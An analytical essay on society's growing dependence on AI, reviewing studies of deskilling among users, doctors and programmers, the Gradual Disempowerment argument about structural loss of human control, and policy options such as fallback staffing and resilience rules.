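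OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. At ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people, and the share among paying users must have been higher because only they could choose it.

Users who lost GPT-4o still had a newer model in the same app, and could reach Claude and Gemini as easily as before. Their distress is evidence of attachment to one model's manner, which is closer to provider dependence than to technology dependence. This form of provider dependence is unusually strict because users could take their saved notes to Claude, but only OpenAI could offer GPT-4o.

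### Four days without a language model

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues looked more closely at what people miss. They asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to avoid language models for four working days. Whenever participants felt the urge to use one, they wrote down what they wanted to ask and what they did instead.

Participants often coped by doing less. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and some put tasks off until the study was over. Participants found searching the web laborious and felt they were imposing on colleagues by asking for help, though two found that people helped more than the models did. Several also understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

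All ten participants said that language models had impeded their learning or skills. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She had never learned the skill, rather than losing it over time.

These impressions come from a few people whom the researchers chose because they relied heavily on AI, and nobody tested their abilities. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, and caution against treating them as evidence of lost skill. Much of the discomfort would fit one participant's comparison to having a broken dishwasher. She could still wash dishes, but she had stopped leaving time for it.

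### Doctors who had used AI

Doctors provide the most direct evidence on whether an established skill fades. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they started using it.

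*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Norway, in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The Polish figures are the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, and the Norwegian figures are the share in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

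| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after having used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in Poland is large enough to matter to patients, but fading skill may not be the cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the change, up from 795 in the three months before. Doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The mix of patients also changed, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result.

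The middle column gives another reason for doubt, because the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before they got it, while AI usually helps doctors find more. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it is what one would expect if busier clinics or different patients had lowered detection both with and without AI.

In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after losing AI. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved, but that gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctors performed the colonoscopies. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become less attentive, whereas the Norwegians knew they no longer had it.

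The Norwegian trial is therefore closer to a real loss of access, and it is the more reassuring of the two. It could still have missed a modest decline, particularly among the less experienced doctors, some of whom performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

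### Skills that people never learn

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 software developers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had had the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

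The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, because some people spent a long time writing questions. Those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 percent or more. But people chose their own approach, so keener learners may have been the ones who asked for more explanations, and each approach had only two to seven users.

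Other experiments suggest that the way people use AI affects how well they do without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations. Students who had the AI write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

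Less practice is the most likely reason for the losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one task as those with it. Two days later, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of the others.

AI may also make people less willing to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent of those problems and the control group solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who failed most of the earlier problems, which removed weak participants from the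 control group while equally weak ones in the AI group stayed in because they had the assistant's help. When the researchers fixed this in a second experiment, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the control group 77 percent.

In that second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped more than the control group did. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to do fractions, so the result is better evidence of missed practice and lower effort than of lost skill. It also can't show what years of use would do.

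For an employer, it may eventually make no difference whether workers lost a skill or never learned it. A firm whose senior developers can all work without AI is safe for now. But if its junior developers never learn to find errors themselves, nobody at the firm will be able to after the senior ones retire.

### When the old staff or process has gone

An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI even if every employee keeps her skills. The participants in South Korea are a small example. Their work took longer than they had expected, and one had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. If a manager sets deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses AI, an employee who loses access will miss them even if she writes as well as ever.

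There is little evidence of whole organisations losing the ability to work without AI. In March 2026, some Pentagon staff went back to doing Claude's work by hand in Excel, so they evidently still could. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive concluded that the focus on cost had lowered quality. But Klarna kept the assistant, and a company can train someone to answer customers' questions fairly quickly, whereas a hospital that had stopped training radiologists would need many years to replace them.

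An employer could find out how much it depends on AI by switching it off in one department for a day and recording which work slows down and which stops. Slower work would suggest that AI is better at it or that staff are out of practice, and records from before the employer adopted AI could help tell these apart. Work that stops would suggest that people, skills or procedures are missing. Keeping enough staff to pass such a test is a monthly expense that is hard to justify when competitors don't pay it.

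## Whether a whole society could stop relying on AI

A hospital that has stopped training radiologists can hire them from one that hasn't. If every hospital in the country had stopped, there would be nobody to hire, and the country would have to rebuild the profession while its neighbours kept using AI. Dependence can therefore be much harder to reverse for a society than for any one organisation in it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence could become effectively irreversible, and that people could lose control of their economies and governments without any AI system rebelling.

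### The argument in four steps

The argument has four main steps, each with an economic and a political side.

| Step | Economic side | Political side |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and consent | Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers | States need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and people willing to obey the law |
| 2. AI reduces that need | Income moves from workers to whoever owns the AI | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and AI takes over police and military work |
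| 3. Competition punishes those who hold back | A firm that keeps people in charge loses to faster, cheaper rivals | A country that keeps people in charge falls behind richer, better-armed ones |
| 4. Dependence in one area weakens correction in another | Companies spend AI profits on lobbying against limits | People who live on state payments have less hold over the state that is meant to correct the economy |

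Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for people's work. States also need people, since even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. They also extend the argument to culture, which has always needed people to create it and pass it on.

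Invented figures can show how the second step works for a government. Suppose it collects $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on company profits, and that spending $5 billion a year on schools and clinics raises wages by 10 percent. Wage taxes then rise by $8 billion, which more than covers the spending. If AI does most of the work, and the government collects $20 billion from wages and $80 billion from AI profits, the same spending brings in only $2 billion. The government may still want healthy, educated citizens, but it no longer needs them for revenue.

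Something similar happens in *rentier states*, which get more of their income from sources such as oil than from taxes. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and worry less about everyone else. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but goes too far in claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Norway has remained a democracy despite earning a lot from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work.

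The strength of the argument depends on why institutions serve people now. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit writes that they do so mostly because people are useful to them. Pensioners are some evidence against this. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote and partly because workers have parents and expect to grow old. Kulveit could answer that those workers are still useful, and that no country has yet had to look after a population that isn't useful.

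*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave their social mechanisms underdeveloped. This seems fair, particularly for the political side. A government doesn't stop holding elections just because it collects less tax from wages. Someone has to abolish them or make them meaningless, and Kulveit and colleagues are better at explaining why this would become easier than at explaining who would do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back.

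### Why more suppliers would not help

In this argument, each firm keeps using AI because its rivals do. Unlike platform lock-in, this dependence could persist even if every firm were free to change supplier and pleased with its AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the result as an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. A manager may even wish that no firm had automated, like the students who kept using apps they wanted to disappear.

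Making it easier to change AI supplier doesn't make it easier for a society to stop relying on AI, and competition between suppliers may make it harder. Suppose an insurer answers 200,000 letters a year and a clerk costs $5 a letter. If one company sells the only good AI and charges $4 a letter, keeping the clerks costs an extra $200,000 a year, which the insurer might accept to stay independent. If ten companies compete and the price falls to 50 cents, keeping the clerks costs an extra $900,000. The insurer can now change supplier easily, but it has a much stronger reason to let its clerks go.

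Having many suppliers would still protect the insurer if one failed or withdrew its model. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out, humanity's resilience has historically depended on having many parts that fail for different reasons. Ten AI companies would offer less protection if they all rented computers from the same cloud provider.

### When to make rules

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, a government can control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Italy's ban on ChatGPT fits the first half of the dilemma, because it came when a ban was still easy to impose but nobody knew what the technology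 would lead to.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He recommended technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few large ones, and having several technologies available avoids reliance on any one of them. But this flexibility means giving up some economies of scale, which raises costs even when nothing goes wrong.

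He also described a trap he called the *hedging circle*. Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations in case it did, and consumers then responded by using more electricity. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar circle for skills. Firms that expect AI to take over a kind of work stop training people for it, and later need the AI because too few people can do the work. This could happen even if the forecast overestimated AI.

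Late control has worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds, from some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, that control often lags behind a technology and then catches up. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. Tighter rules also cut estimated annual US deaths from coal-fired power generation from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, long after the country had come to rely on coal. But late control is good enough only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article also lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that rules can easily miss their target.

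The choice between early and late rules therefore depends partly on what can be undone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for letting judges adapt the law case by case, because technological forecasts are unreliable and early laws risk biased enforcement and capture by the industries they regulate. That argument is good for harms a court can remedy later, but weaker for the loss of a profession, which a court cannot restore. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for acting early on tax, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

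The Institute for Law & AI argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to preserve society's options. Rules that preserve options seem the best response to Collingridge's dilemma, because they don't require anyone to know yet which harms AI will cause. For example, a requirement to keep training radiologists would be useful in many futures, while detailed instructions for using a 2026 model would soon be out of date.

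### Electricity and the pace of adoption

A modern city could not function for long without electricity, yet few people feel that electricity has disempowered them. That is a good reason not to treat dependence on AI as a harm in itself. But electrified factories still needed workers, who could strike and paid taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. If they are wrong about that, AI is much more like electricity, and most of their argument fails.

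Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Electricity had barely affected measured productivity nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories first had to change their layout and how they organised work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old, and some software work has changed much faster, as the 11-day rewrite of Bun showed. The comparison with factories is more persuasive for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and people have to change how they work together.

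Slow adoption counts against an argument about gradual change only if people use the time to adjust, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence that they can. Competition once led American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies to neglect safety, until regulation made the firms bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. But they concede that when a person must approve every decision, the approval usually becomes a formality or the system loses to a less safe competitor.

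Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a firm gains by evading it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to race, because accidents from unsafe AI mainly hurt the country that allows them. This argument is convincing for a faulty medical system, but less so for an economy that grows faster by needing fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although military competition is one of the strongest reasons for a state not to hold back. They consider dangers such as concentrated power and democratic backsliding extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, so the two sides disagree most about whether people could recover.

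### What would replace AI

Governments have also withdrawn technologies that whole industries relied on. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. People kept driving and using refrigerators because refiners had other ways to prevent knocking and chemical companies had other gases to sell.

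AI has no single substitute of this kind, and the alternatives vary from job to job.

| Job that AI does | Possible substitute | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring loan applications | A simple statistical formula | A current formula that staff know how to use |
| Answering insurance letters | Clerks | Trained clerks, or time to hire them |
| Reading medical scans | Radiologists | A profession that still trains newcomers |
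| Rewriting half a million lines of code in 11 days | Programmers, but much more slowly | Programmers, and perhaps a year to wait |

Simple formulas are more useful than they may sound. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The last row is harder because nothing else can produce software at AI's speed. A society used to that much new software would have to accept less of it.

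The bans on leaded fuel and CFCs also suggest a narrower aim than giving up AI. Governments banned a fuel additive without banning cars. They could likewise withdraw AI from particular uses, such as deciding court cases, and keep it elsewhere. Human judges are an obvious substitute, provided that the courts still have enough of them.

### Keeping services running without AI

A fallback plan for running a service temporarily without AI doesn't have to match the service's normal output. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a week with AI and has 40 staff, who could decide 50 each by hand, or 2,000 in total. If a fifth of claims come from people with no other income, the office could still pay all of those on time while the rest wait. Matching its normal output would take 200 staff. But if the office has cut its staff to 10, it can decide only 500 claims a week, and 1,500 people with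 no other income will have to wait each week.

Engineers already plan for failures in other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit. Nuclear power stations and airlines also build backups into their equipment, procedures and training, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. This is easier for them because they are technically competent organisations and almost everyone accepts the need for strict safety. But the manager of an ordinary office may see a backup for AI as a waste of money.

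Preparing to lose a supplier is different from preparing to lose AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires them to plan how they would leave an outside IT supplier that supports a critical function, whether by moving to another supplier or by bringing the work in-house. A bank that planned to switch from Claude to Gemini might meet that requirement and still be unable to work without a language model. A hospital's generator protects it from a failure of the grid, but the hospital still depends on electricity. An open-weight model on a bank's own computers would protect the bank in the same way. It would keep the bank working through a supplier's outage, but not if a fault or a new law made such models unusable.

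In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments neglect resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, because building it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. By contrast, a president can restrict AI companies with a single order. The essay is mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but fallback staffing needs the same kind of slow, coordinated work.

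A legal duty to keep spare staff could make them less of a competitive handicap. If every insurer in a country had to be able to answer urgent letters by hand for a month, none would lose customers to a domestic rival because it kept enough clerks to do so. The duty would still raise their costs relative to foreign insurers. It would be cheapest to introduce while many people who know how to do the work are still doing it.
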